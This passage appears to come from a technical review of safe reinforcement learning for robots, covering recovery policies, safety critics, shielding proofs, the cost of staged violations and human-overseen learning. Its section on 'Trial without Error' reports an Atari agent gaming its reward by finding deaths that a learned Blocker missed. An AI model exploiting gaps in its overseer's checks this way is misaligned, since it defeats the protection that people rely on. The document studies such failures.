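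Late alarms and failed recoveries are easy to confuse, because in both cases the recovery policy is in control when the carton falls. An alarm is late only if no controller could have prevented the accident from that point. In a simulator, a designer can check this by returning to the handover and trying many other action sequences. If one of them keeps the carton from falling, the alarm came in time and the recovery policy failed.

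### Which policy was in control

Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded how often the recovery policy was already active when a violation happened. The two open navigation tasks had too few violations for a useful breakdown.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Recovery by planning |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Image Maze | 72% | 58% |
| Object Extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Object Extraction (Dynamic Obstacle) | 55% | 27% |
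| Physical robot with obstacles | 0% | not run |

In Object Extraction, the critic nearly always raised the alarm before a block toppled. However, this breakdown counts alarms that came too late as failures of the recovery policy, so the 95% does not show whether late alarms or failed recoveries were more common.

The percentages also don't measure the number of violations. The two versions have almost the same share in Object Extraction, although the planner had a much better ratio of successes to violations. A low share can result from a good recovery policy. Suppose a robot meets 100 dangers and the critic misses 20 of them. If the recovery policy fails in 25 of the other 80, it is active in 56% of the violations. If it fails in only 7, it is active in 26%. Something similar may explain why the planner has the lower share in the task with the moving arm.

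On the physical robot, every violation happened while the recovery policy was inactive, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented any of them. The critic's errors must have been large, because with the settings used there, an action certain to cause a collision on the next step should score 0.55, 11 times the risk threshold of 0.05. The critic's input images were only 48 by 64 pixels, and the robot's cable-driven arms are not very precise, so the robot may sometimes have hit an obstacle that the commanded movement would have missed. These results come from three runs.

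Thananjeyan and colleagues find the results of most of the simulated tasks encouraging, because a robot with a weak recovery policy could use the same alarm to call a person. That would help when recovery fails, but a late alarm would leave the person, like the recovery policy, too little time to act.

### How missed alarms and failed recoveries add up

Shithil and Liu's detection rates, the shares of unsafe runs that their critic flagged, let us estimate how many dangers would get past a fallback. They do not report how often their recovery policy succeeds once it takes over. For illustration, the following table assumes that it succeeds 90% of the time and that every alarm comes early enough.

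| Task | Conditions | Unsafe runs flagged | Missed, per 100 | Recovery fails, per 100 | Violations, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB insertion | Familiar | 82% | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| USB insertion | Shifted | 57% | 43 | 6 | 49 |
| Block stack | Familiar | 92% | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Block stack | Shifted | 73% | 27 | 7 | 34 |
| Nut and peg | Familiar | 66% | 34 | 7 | 41 |
| Nut and peg | Shifted | 48% | 52 | 5 | 57 |

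In the USB task, about 26 of 100 dangerous runs would end in a violation in familiar conditions and about 49 in shifted ones. A perfect recovery policy would lower these figures only to 18 and 43. Improving the critic would help more in every row except the block stack in familiar conditions, where missed alarms and failed recoveries contribute about equally to violations.

The shifted figures are probably too low. Like the critic, the recovery policy learned from demonstrations, so unfamiliar objects or cables may well make it less reliable. If its success rate fell to 70% along with the critic's detection rate, 60 of the 100 dangerous USB runs would end in a violation. Some of the flagged runs would also be flagged too late to prevent one.

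A robot that escapes one danger can meet another in the same attempt. If each danger independently had a 26% chance of ending in a violation, a robot that met five would have a 78% chance of at least one violation.

### How reliable a recovery policy has to be

Daneshmand and colleagues measured how often recoveries succeed by replaying the recovery policy from states that a trained task policy had led the robot into. Recoveries on the Ant succeeded 70 to 91% of the time, depending on how the task policy had been trained, compared with 97 to 100% on the HalfCheetah and the Go1. These figures come from one trained robot of each kind per method.

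Small differences in this rate matter because interventions are frequent. With SafeExplorer, 8.7% of interventions on the Ant ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on the HalfCheetah. If interventions are independent, the Ant has a 60% chance of falling at least once in ten interventions, compared with about 2% for the HalfCheetah.

A weak recovery policy can be worse than none. On Walker2D, a two-legged robot that falls over quickly, Daneshmand and colleagues kept the trigger the same and changed only the recovery policy. A policy that could recover from 97% of the test states cut falls to about a quarter of PPO's. Two others, which recovered from 72% and 58%, led to about three times as many falls as having no recovery policy, and the robot learned almost nothing.

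With a recovery policy that saved the robot from 72% of the states in which it would otherwise fall, the robot fell about every 70 steps, compared with every 210 for PPO without a recovery policy. The weak recovery policy probably prevented the task policy from learning. The robot kept leaving the safe region and passing control to a recovery policy that often failed, then started again without having learned to stay upright. The unprotected robot also fell often, but it gradually learned to walk.

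#### The screening test

Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing a recovery policy before any task training begins. Their test works as follows.

1. Let a simulated robot walk without any protection.
2. Save its state each time it first crosses the boundary at which the recovery policy would take over. Collect 200 such states for each boundary.
3. Check that most of them are really dangerous. For Walker2D, between 88 and 97% led to a fall within about 15 to 20 steps if nothing intervened.
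4. Start the recovery policy from each saved state.
5. Record the catch rate, which is the share of attempts in which the robot gets back to the safe region before it falls.

The test also helps distinguish late alarms from failed recoveries. One controller recovered from 97% of the states at this boundary, so a takeover there usually leaves enough time to recover. Most of the weaker controllers' failures must therefore have been failed recoveries.

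It is not yet clear what catch rate is high enough. The two weaker controllers, with catch rates of 58 and 72%, did equally badly, so there seems to be a threshold between 72 and 97%, but Daneshmand and colleagues tested nothing in that range. The 97% was measured on 200 states, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 94 to 99%. Those states all came from one unprotected robot, but the Ant results show that the same recovery policy can do better or worse depending on the task policy it has to rescue.

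A recovery policy that passes the test can still be of little use if the trigger is wrong. Walker2D's original trigger, like the Go1's, could let a robot that sank without tilting fall before the recovery policy took over. Walker2D counts as fallen once its height drops by 0.55, but the trigger's limit on distance from the normal posture grew past this value during training. With this trigger, 61% of falls happened in attempts where the recovery policy never took over, and the 97% controller reduced falls by only 7 to 13%.

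These were missed alarms, though no learned critic was involved. Daneshmand and colleagues corrected the distance formula by dividing its height and tilt terms by the deviations at which the robot counts as fallen, so a distance of about 1 means a fall, whether measured by height or by tilt. The next table shows the results of letting the limit grow to different final values, all with the 97% controller.

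| Final limit | Falls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9,634 | 636 |
| 0.45 | 17,722 | 333 |
| 0.85 | 29,984 | 283 |
| No recovery policy | 37,954 | 848 |

Falls were more common when the controller took over later, as one would expect if the alarms came too late. But Daneshmand and colleagues measured a catch rate of 96 to 99% at every distance they tested, so the screening test would not have predicted this result. Designers therefore have to check the trigger and the recovery policy together.

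### What a proof needs

Tests can show that a fallback usually works, while a proof can show that it always works, or works with a stated probability, if certain assumptions hold. A gripper moving straight towards a carton illustrates the main assumptions.

Suppose that the gripper is moving at 20 centimetres per second and can brake at 100 centimetres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

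20² / (2 × 100) = 2 centimetres

If the controller makes a decision every tenth of a second, the gripper covers another 2 centimetres before the next decision. The task policy may therefore keep this speed for one more step only if the carton is at least 4 centimetres away. Otherwise the gripper has to brake now.

This reasoning depends on three pieces of knowledge:

- A limit on how the robot can behave. If the brake sometimes achieves only 80 centimetres per second squared, the stopping distance is 2.5 centimetres and the limit has to be 4.5.
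- A verified backup. Braking is simple enough for an engineer to calculate its effect.
- A set of states in which the backup can always keep the robot safe. Here, it contains every combination of speed and distance from which braking stops the gripper in time. Once the gripper starts braking inside this set, it never leaves it, so the set is called invariant.

If a worn part reduces the braking to 60 centimetres per second squared, the gripper needs 3.3 centimetres to stop and may hit the carton, even though the calculation was correct for the braking it assumed.

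### Reachability and shielding

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can find the set of safe states when no simple formula for it exists. It works backwards from constraint violations. A state is unsafe if some disturbance within the assumed limits could force a violation whatever the robot did. All other states are safe, and the calculation also provides the actions that keep the robot in them.

Fisac and colleagues published a reachability-based framework for learning controllers in 2018. The learning controller acts freely inside the safe set, and a safety controller takes over at the edge. According to Thananjeyan and colleagues, the guarantee assumes known dynamics and a set that is invariant under every allowed disturbance. They add that Recovery RL would have similar theoretical properties under the same assumptions. But they designed it partly for robots that learn from camera images, where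 they say the dynamics are often impossible to describe exactly.

Reachability also requires a lot of computation. A gripper described by its position and speed has 10,000 states if each can take 100 values. Shithil and Liu's USB robot is described by 19 such quantities, which would give 10³⁸ states even without its camera images.

Shielding checks each proposed action before the robot carries it out and replaces unsafe ones with a backup action. Recovery RL's handover rule does the same, but a shield in the strict sense derives the check from a model of the environment and an exact definition of what is forbidden. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018. One could build such a shield for a robot moving on a grid.

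1. Mark every cell that contains a carton.
2. Mark every cell from which each available move might lead to a marked cell.
3. Repeat the second step until there are no new cells to mark.
4. During learning, block any move that might lead to a marked cell.

If the robot starts in an unmarked cell, it always has at least one permitted move and never reaches a carton. The proof applies to a real shelf only if the model includes everything the robot and the cartons can do. If a carton can slide into a neighbouring cell and the model leaves this out, the shield will permit moves that cause accidents.

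A major attraction of shielding is that the task policy can be any neural network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) points out that an engineer only has to verify the backup policy, which can be much simpler than the task policy.

### Comparing the action with the backup

In 2021, Wagener and colleagues published a method whose trigger depends on an advantage, which compares one action with another. Daneshmand and colleagues credit it with a proof that the agent is safe with the interventions in place, though they object that its policy updates do not correct the bias from mixed data. Applied to risk, an advantage can be written as

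A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_backup)

where Q is the discounted probability of a violation if the robot takes one action and then leaves control to the backup. Unlike a fixed threshold, a rule that uses the advantage intervenes only when the backup is safer by some margin η.

A standard result on the difference between two policies shows how much protection a rule of this kind can give. If every action that the rule permits has an advantage of at most η, then

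risk with the rule ≤ risk of the backup alone + η / (1 − γ_risk)

For example, if the backup alone has a risk of 2%, η is 0.001 and γ_risk is 0.99, the limit is 12%. This limit is relative to the backup's own risk, so an unreliable backup makes the guarantee weak.

The limit also assumes that Q is exact. If a learned critic's estimates can be wrong by up to 0.01, both terms in the advantage can be wrong by that amount, and the rule may permit actions with a true advantage of 0.021. The last term in the limit then becomes 2.1, and since no probability exceeds 1, the limit guarantees nothing. With γ_risk at 0.8, the same errors would add only 0.1, but the limit would then apply to a quantity that gives little weight to violations more than a few steps away.

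### Learning the dynamics and keeping a guarantee

Goodall and Belardinelli relax the usual assumption that the designer knows the dynamics. Their method learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, which predict the next state as a normal distribution that is wider where the robot has recorded fewer similar transitions. The backup is a simple linear controller that pushes the system back towards a resting point and has an invariant set around that point.

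At each step, the method decides as follows whether the task policy may act.

1. Predict the next state if the robot carries out the task policy's action.
2. Predict the following states if the backup then takes over, up to a horizon of N steps.
3. Estimate the probability that all of these states are safe and that the robot reaches the invariant set.
4. Carry out the proposed action if this probability is at least 1 − ε_t, and otherwise use the backup.

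The task policy can therefore leave the invariant set, as long as the backup can very likely bring the robot back. A longer horizon gives the backup more time and makes the shield less restrictive, but takes more computation.

Under their theorem, the robot stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − ε if three conditions hold. The backup must keep the robot inside the invariant set once it is there. The robot must start in this set, and the whole set must be safe. The failure probabilities permitted at each step, ε_t, must add up to ε.

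The proof starts from a state in which the backup can keep the robot safe indefinitely. Before each action of the task policy, the check establishes that a way back to safety exists with probability at least 1 − ε_t. If the next check fails, the robot takes that way back. The probability that any of these returns fails is at most the sum of the ε_t.

For an attempt of 120 steps with a total permitted risk of 1%, the permitted failure probability per step is only about 0.0083%. Some earlier shielding methods estimated such probabilities by simulating many possible outcomes with a known model. By the rule of three, the robot would need about 36,000 simulated returns without a failure to support that figure, and it would have to run them before every action. Goodall and Belardinelli calculate the probability directly from the predicted distributions. They report no violations in their experiments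 on a set of continuous control tasks, including balancing a pole on a moving cart.

The method still requires a lot of prior knowledge. Disturbances must stay within known limits, the sensor noise must have a known size, and the dynamics must be smooth enough that a small change in the state or action has only a limited effect on the next state. The Gaussian processes must also be well calibrated, so that their stated uncertainty matches their actual errors. Goodall and Belardinelli assume access to the backup and its invariant set. Computing that set requires prior knowledge of how the system behaves near its resting point.

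These assumptions are less likely to hold when objects are in contact. A carton pushed near its tipping point may settle back or fall over. The method summarises each prediction by a mean and a spread, so it could represent both outcomes as one wide distribution centred on a half-fallen carton. The calculated probability could then be wrong even if the original predictions were good.

### Which assumptions learned components break

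The three main recovery methods replace much of this prior knowledge with learned networks, which makes them usable on more robots but leaves any proof of safety incomplete.

| A proof needs | In the gripper example | In the recovery methods |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the dynamics | The brake never drops below a known strength | A learned model with no proven limit on its error, or no model |
| A verified backup | Braking | A neural network tested on a finite number of states |
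| An invariant set | All states from which braking works | A learned critic's estimate, or a region chosen by hand |
| An exact definition of a violation | Contact with the carton | Sometimes a learned classifier or human labels |

Thananjeyan and colleagues claim that Recovery RL keeps the agent away from likely violations if the critic is correct and the recovery policy's actions lower the risk. But these two conditions are the most doubtful, and the violations in their experiments show that each can fail. The networks also keep changing during online learning, so a proof about the pretrained recovery policy would no longer apply after the first update. Thananjeyan and colleagues left formal guarantees to future work.

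Shithil and Liu keep their recovery policy fixed, which removes that obstacle, but their critic's uncertainty estimate has not been proven to bound the critic's error. Daneshmand and colleagues also use a fixed recovery policy, but their safe region is not invariant because the policy sometimes fails to bring the robot back. Their theorem about the masked gradient concerns learning, not safety, and would hold even if the recovery policy failed every time.

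Stronger guarantees can also mean less freedom to explore. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) presents guarantees for the more cautious algorithms, which keep the robot close to states from which it has already completed the task. These guarantees require known dynamics, which may include randomness. Recovery RL lets the robot explore a larger region, but without such guarantees.

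A designer can use different approaches for different hazards. The fridge and its shelves stay in place and an engineer can measure how quickly the arm stops, so it may be possible to prove that the arm will not hit them. A learned recovery policy could deal with the cartons, whose weight and friction with the shelf are harder to know in advance. The verified backup would have to check the recovery policy's actions as well, because a retreat from a leaning carton could drive the arm into the side of the fridge.

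## What the pretraining data costs

A learned recovery policy for the cartons needs recordings of cartons that fall or nearly fall. Making these recordings takes people's time and the use of a robot, and some cartons break. The table lists the main costs and what the three main studies report about each.

| Cost | Thananjeyan and colleagues | Shithil and Liu | Daneshmand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
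| Operators' time and skill | Not reported | Not reported | No operators |
| Robot time | 6,000 and 10,000 transitions for two tasks on the surgical robot | Not reported for the offline data | Equivalent of 28 to 69 hours, in simulation |
| Violations | 363 to 3,466 violating transitions per task | At least 50 failed attempts per task | 168 to 17,723 falls per robot |
| Work close to failure | Scripted, time not reported | 150 or 200 steered recoveries per task | Random bad starting positions in simulation |
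| Labelling | Time not reported | Time not reported | Automatic |
| Repetition | New data for each task | New data and thresholds for each task | New recovery policy and boundary for each robot |

Among the burdens of collecting pretraining data, violations are the best documented and human work is the least. Shithil and Liu report that each online session lasted three hours, but not how long people spent steering the 200 recoveries for the USB task or marking the failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues used scripts instead of steering, but someone had to write and tune them.

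### Hours of human work

Recent papers on learning from demonstrations include enough timings to estimate roughly how long the data would take to collect. In *Traj2Action* (2025), 1,003 robot demonstrations of four tasks took 301 minutes of recording and 278 minutes of resetting, or about 35 seconds each. Operators in *Reverse to Advance* (2026) needed about 50 seconds per demonstration for four difficult tasks. In one cable-routing session in *Mulligan* (2026), 200 episodes took 5.2 hours, or 94 seconds each. At these rates, 200 recoveries would take between two and five hours.

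Recording a recovery could take less time than recording a whole task because it is shorter, or more time because it is harder to set up. *EgoRecovery* (2026) lists four steps for every recovery recorded on a robot: stage a failure, check that it is valid, steer the correction and reset the hardware. An operator may need several tries to get a carton to lean against the gripper at 10 degrees.

Papers rarely report operator hours for recoveries separately, and they count the hours they do report in different ways. Most of the robot times in *Mulligan* cover only recorded movement, not resets, object placement or pauses. In the one timed session, the robot moved for 104 minutes, a third of the elapsed time. *RaC* (2025), which collects human recoveries and corrections, sets its data budget in hours or time steps, and a count of time steps leaves out everything that happens between recordings.

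Larger projects report total hours of data. *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026) gives its total in the title, and the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes a data set with 531.7 hours of remote-controlled robot work. Neither total shows what it takes to collect a single recovery.

Some people also produce better data than others in the same amount of time. *Learning Where it Matters* (2026) compares an expert with a novice and finds that the quality of demonstrations depends on the operator's skill, which affects how often the trained policy succeeds. Difficult tasks also caused more failed attempts and considerable strain on the operator.

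Even a skilled operator can fail to rescue the robot. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025), one of 20 trials with remotely controlled recovery failed, at least partly because of how the operator steered. The robot stopped safely, but someone collecting recovery demonstrations would have had to discard that attempt and stage the original failure again. With 20 trials, the true failure rate could be from about 0.1% to 25%.

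### Whether staged violations should count

Thananjeyan and colleagues leave the violations they staged out of their results, including the 649 violating transitions on the surgical robot. This makes for a fair comparison with methods that received the same offline data, but a less fair one with the unconstrained and reward-penalty methods, which needed no staged collisions.

A researcher comparing how well algorithms use a given data set can leave out the staged violations, but someone deciding whether to use a recovery policy at all has to count them, because they would not happen without one.

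Including them does not mean that each one counts as much as an accident during exploration. Let U be the number of violations without a fallback, P the number with one, and S the number staged beforehand. Let w be the harm done by a staged violation, relative to an uncontrolled one. The fallback reduces total harm if

U − P > wS

In Shithil and Liu's USB task, a three-hour session had 56 unsafe events without a fallback and 15 with the full method. Just setting the thresholds took 50 failed attempts. If each of these did as much harm as an unsafe event during learning, the total after one session would be 65 with the fallback and 56 without it. After two sessions, the totals would be 80 with it and 112 without it. If a staged failure did only a tenth as much harm, the total would be lower with the fallback even after one session. The failures used to train the safety critic would add to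 the totals with the fallback.

The value of w is hard to determine. Gently tipping a carton may do a hundredth of the damage of knocking it off a shelf, but forcing a connector against a motherboard can do the same damage whether or not it was staged. A person can also clear bystanders from the room before staging an accident. Since readers will disagree about w, studies should report staged and online violations separately and describe how severe the staged ones were.

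### SafeExplorer's full accounting

Daneshmand and colleagues report the number of falls during pretraining, which most studies leave out. Their recovery policies learned in simulation without human demonstrators, so the falls below took no operator time and damaged nothing. Adding them to the later falls gives the method's total if every pretraining fall counted as much as a fall during task learning, which means setting w to 1.

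| | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls with PPO | 3,899 | 37,600 | 17,458 |
| Falls with SafeExplorer | 15.3 | 866 | 830 |
| Falls during recovery pretraining | 168 | 17,723 | 5,469 |
| Reduction, pretraining left out | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |
| Reduction, pretraining included | 21.3 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |

On the Ant, pretraining caused about 20 times as many falls as the task learning that followed. Daneshmand and colleagues accept that their method moves falls into pretraining, where failures are controlled and do little harm, rather than eliminating them. They suggest that on hardware, pretraining could take place in a controlled rig.

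Even with these falls included, SafeExplorer causes fewer in total than PPO on every robot. On the Ant, it would also do less total harm in a single run unless a pretraining fall were more than about twice as harmful as a later one. The limit is about three times for the Go1 and 23 times for the HalfCheetah.

Pretraining involved somewhat more falls than the table shows. For each robot, the researchers used a version of the recovery policy saved before the end of pretraining and counted falls only up to that point. Counting to the end of pretraining gives 199, 21,425 and 5,798 falls, which lowers the reductions to 18.2, 1.7 and 2.6 times. This count is more realistic for a designer who has to train for longer before knowing which version to keep. The HalfCheetah figure is also uncertain because it depends on a rule for ending attempts early, and the researchers no longer have a record of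 that rule.

Unsuccessful candidates also add falls. On Walker2D, the recovery policy in the best set-up fell 1,027 times during pretraining, and counting those falls lowers the reduction from 3.9-fold to 3.6-fold. Another candidate fell 586 times, and counting its falls too lowers the reduction to 3.4-fold.

Pretraining also takes time. At normal speed, it would have taken about 69 hours for the HalfCheetah, 42 for the Ant and 28 for the Go1. Daneshmand and colleagues contrast their training budgets with a 2023 result by Smith and colleagues, who needed only about 20 minutes of real-world training. A robot that fell as often as the Go1 did with PPO would fall about 130 times in 20 minutes. If pretraining a recovery policy on hardware caused 5,469 falls, the policy would have to prevent every fall in more than 40 such runs to make up for them. Faster learning algorithms therefore weaken the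 case for pretraining that takes many hours or causes many falls.

### Spreading the cost over several runs

A designer pays for pretraining once and can then use the recovery policy in several training runs. If n runs on the Ant share it, the reduction in falls is

37,600n / (866n + 17,723)

The numerator is the number of falls that n runs with PPO would cause. The denominator is the number of falls in n runs with SafeExplorer plus the falls during pretraining, counted once. The same calculation for the other robots gives the following reductions.

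| Runs sharing the recovery policy | HalfCheetah | Ant | Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 80 times | 8.5 times | 9.1 times |
| 20 | 165 times | 21 times | 16 times |
| 40 | 200 times | 29 times | 18 times |
| No pretraining cost | 255 times | 43 times | 21 times |

The reduction reaches half its limit when the pretraining falls, divided by the number of runs, equal the falls during one run of task learning. This takes about 7 runs for the Go1, 11 for the HalfCheetah and 20 for the Ant. The Ant needs the most runs because it had the most pretraining falls relative to its falls during task learning.

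Daneshmand and colleagues used a recovery policy in 40 training runs in their study. Researchers repeat training to compare algorithms and average out chance, but someone who only wants a robot that can run has little reason to repeat it 40 times. Once one robot has learned the task, its policy can be copied to identical robots without further exploration. Outside research, most reuse of the recovery policy would come from failed or revised training runs and from new tasks, so n may be closer to 5 than to 40.

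### When reuse is legitimate

The formula assumes that the recovery policy works as well in the last run as in the first. This is reasonable if the robot and the dangers stay the same. A Go1 that has learned to run forwards can use the same recovery policy while it learns to turn, since the danger is still falling and the robot still recovers by standing upright.

Suppose the Go1 has to carry a tray of glasses. A sideways thrust of the leg may keep the robot upright but throw the glasses off. The task has added a violation that the recovery policy never learned to avoid. The fridge robot has the opposite problem when it has to pour milk. It must tilt the carton, but a safety critic that treats every tilt of 15 degrees as a violation would stop it.

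Changing the definition of danger does not always require new recordings. If the log includes the carton's angle at each step, a program can replace a limit of 15 degrees with one of 10 and compute new labels without running the robot again. Raising the limit to 30 degrees is harder if every recording stopped at 15. New labels also don't help when the robot changes, because the same command may then have a different effect. A heavier gripper, for example, pushes the carton differently.

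Even when the robot and the dangers stay the same, a new task policy can bring the robot into states where recovery is less reliable, as the Ant results showed. A designer should therefore repeat the screening test before reusing a recovery policy. This takes little effort in simulation, but on hardware it means staging more near-failures.

### What other sources cost

Simulation avoids physical damage and can also make human recoveries easier to record. In *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a program returns the simulated robot and objects to their positions in a recorded failure, and a person then steers the robot out of it. Nobody has to rebuild the scene by hand, but people still have to operate the robot and build a simulator realistic enough for the recovery to succeed on hardware.

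People can also demonstrate recoveries with their own hands. Under the same collection rules, including staging, resets and discarded attempts, *EgoRecovery* reports about ten times as many usable recoveries per operator hour as with a remotely controlled robot. In *Traj2Action*, ordinary demonstrations took 7 seconds each by hand instead of 35. But a video of a hand does not contain the robot's actions. *EgoRecovery* still uses 50 robot recoveries per task alongside 300 human ones, and does not use the human recordings to directly train the part of the network that outputs robot actions. A safety critic would have the same difficulty, because it has to learn what the robot's own movements lead to.

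Automation replaces operator time with robot time. In *AnyPos* (2025), people spent two days collecting 33,000 pairs of images and actions, while an automated procedure collected 610,000 in ten hours. *Reverse to Advance* has people demonstrate an easier task and reverses the movements to learn the difficult one. Across four tasks, this reduced operator time from 165 to 71 minutes, but the robot also had to practise by itself for 113 minutes.

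Reversing movements and automating collection both save less work when the data are recoveries. A reversed movement follows the same path but does not reproduce the contact forces, which matter when a carton is leaning against the gripper. In *Learning Where it Matters*, automated collection produced three to five times as many episodes as human operators did in the same time, mainly because nobody had to reset the scene by hand. A robot that has just spilled milk cannot reset the scene by itself, so staged violations benefit least from automation.

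Using logs from earlier tasks requires no new accidents, but someone has to find and label the violations, and the old conditions may no longer apply. *MESA* (2021) reduces that risk by adapting the safety critic to the new environment. But its critic starts out pessimistic because the earlier data consist largely of violations, so the robot may hand over control more often than necessary at first. The method avoids the burden of collecting violations only if those from the earlier environments are already on record. If someone has to stage them for this purpose, that burden shifts to the earlier environments.

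Learning the task entirely offline causes no further violations during training, but Daneshmand and colleagues point out that failures also occurred while the data were being collected, and that the data's coverage limits how good the policy can become. For the fridge robot, the recordings would have to cover the whole task of fetching milk, whereas a recovery policy needs data only on situations close to an accident. Daneshmand and colleagues consider online learning with a recovery policy preferable when no adequate data set exists or when a recovery policy takes fewer resources than collecting one. If the data already exist, or if even one fall during training would be unacceptable, offline learning is the better choice.

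## People intervening while the agent learns

People could spend their hours watching the robot while it learns instead of staging accidents and steering recoveries. A person who stops the gripper just before it hits a carton does the job of the recovery policy, and nobody has to tip a carton over beforehand. But someone has to keep watching for as long as the robot might do harm, so much of the research on this approach is about shortening that time.

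### Blocking actions and imitating the blocks

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested whether an agent could learn without ever taking a catastrophic action, meaning one that the person in charge would not accept at any stage of training.

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. A person who watches every step lets the action through or replaces it with a safe one.
3. If the person blocks the action, the agent receives a penalty.
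4. The program records each state and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
5. A neural network called the Blocker learns from these records, by supervised learning, to imitate the person's decisions.
6. Once the Blocker does well on records held back from its training, it replaces the person and stays in place permanently.

The Blocker resembles a safety critic, but its labels come from a person's predictions of harm instead of recorded accidents, so it can learn that a push is dangerous even if the robot never carried it out.

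Saunders and colleagues tested human intervention on three Atari games. Two of the researchers oversaw the agent for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The Blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed. Without oversight, the agent had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with oversight |
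|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

The death rate in Road Runner fell fiftyfold, but the agent still died about 100 times in every million frames. The researchers also chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, for example by moving the paddle up. A robot arm that is already moving too fast to stop is a harder case.

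An earlier Blocker for Road Runner failed after 16 million frames, when the agent found a way to die that the Blocker did not prevent. Dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat part of the first level, where it scores more points than on the second, so the reward favoured any death that the Blocker missed. The agent moved along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the coyote, a scene unlike the Blocker's training examples. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

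A safety critic could face the same pressure wherever a violation increases the agent's total reward, as an early topple can in the block task. The task policy may then drift towards dangerous actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

The experiments also suggest why the Blocker has to stay in place after the human phase. An agent that continued to receive large penalties after that phase, but whose actions were no longer blocked, had far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but it never stopped having them. Further tests in Pong suggested that this was because an agent that rarely meets a danger gradually forgets what it has learned about it. The agent attempted a catastrophic action about once in 80 games while it was still learning, and about once in 330 with its weights frozen.

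A single Blocker can work with different agents. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs, including one that the researchers had previously trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

### How the labour grows

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time with a simple formula:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 4.4 hours.

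The ratio ρ causes most of the difficulty. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the overseers had started with an agent that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges it can fall off, and the researchers estimate that overseeing it would take at least a year.

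One remedy they suggest is an agent that seeks out catastrophes early in training, which lowers ρ. Staging accidents also lowers it. In Thananjeyan and colleagues' data for the surgical robot, about one transition in nine was a violation, so collecting 120 examples of violations would take only 15 minutes at 0.8 seconds per observation. But the robot actually hits the obstacles, whereas the overseers in Pong only had to see what the agent was about to do.

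### Who decides when to hand over

*BlenDAgger* (2026) divides most methods for learning from interventions into human-gated methods, where a person decides when to take control, and robot-gated methods, where the robot asks for help. Each type has a well-known example in imitation learning, where the policy copies the person's corrections and needs no reward.

Both build on an algorithm called DAgger, which addresses distribution shift by letting the learner act and recording what an expert would do in the states it reaches. At each step, the robot carries out the expert's action with some probability, and otherwise its own. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out that this is a poor way to learn from people. A driver whose steering wheel works only part of the time perceives a lag and may overcorrect, and the policy then learns from the overcorrections.

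In HG-DAgger, the person takes full control when the car seems to be in danger and hands it back with a button once the car is safe. The program adds only these stretches of human driving to the training data. Kelly and colleagues tested it on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars, with a second person on board as a safety driver. In the final tests, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while a cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers caution that they had too little data from the car to draw firm conclusions.

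HG-DAgger also uses the timing of people's interventions. Its policy is an ensemble of networks, and it logs how much they disagree each time the person takes over. It then averages the last quarter of these values to set a threshold. In simulation, cars that started where disagreement was above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started where it was below. Designers could use interventions in the same way to set the threshold for a recovery policy, instead of finding it by trial and error as they tend to now.

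*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the robot ask a person for help within a budget. The robot asks when either its novelty value or its risk value is above a threshold. If the person allows requests in 1% of time steps, the program sets each threshold so that 1% of the values seen so far are above it. Risk here means one minus the discounted probability of completing the task, so a harmless failure counts as much as a damaging one. To limit repeated switching, the person stays in control until the risk falls below a stricter limit and the robot's proposed action is close to the person's own.

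The researchers tested it on a simulated robot that had to thread a ring onto a peg. The intervention figures are averages over successful training attempts.

| Method | Success without help | Interventions per attempt | Human actions per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | None | None |
| HG-DAgger | 57% | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73% | 0.88 | 43.6 |

Without either the novelty or the risk trigger, ThriftyDAgger's success rate dropped to 49%. Shithil and Liu's comparison of triggers had a similar result.

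ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than HG-DAgger but needed more work each time. If every interruption takes L extra steps of the person's time, the totals per attempt are 0.88L + 43.6 steps for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger, so ThriftyDAgger takes less of the person's time only if L is more than about 38. These totals leave out the time an HG-DAgger supervisor spends watching, which matters most when one person looks after several robots. In a study with ten participants who each supervised three simulated robots, the robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger. The participants also reported less frustration and mental load with ThriftyDAgger, even though they played a card-matching game between requests.

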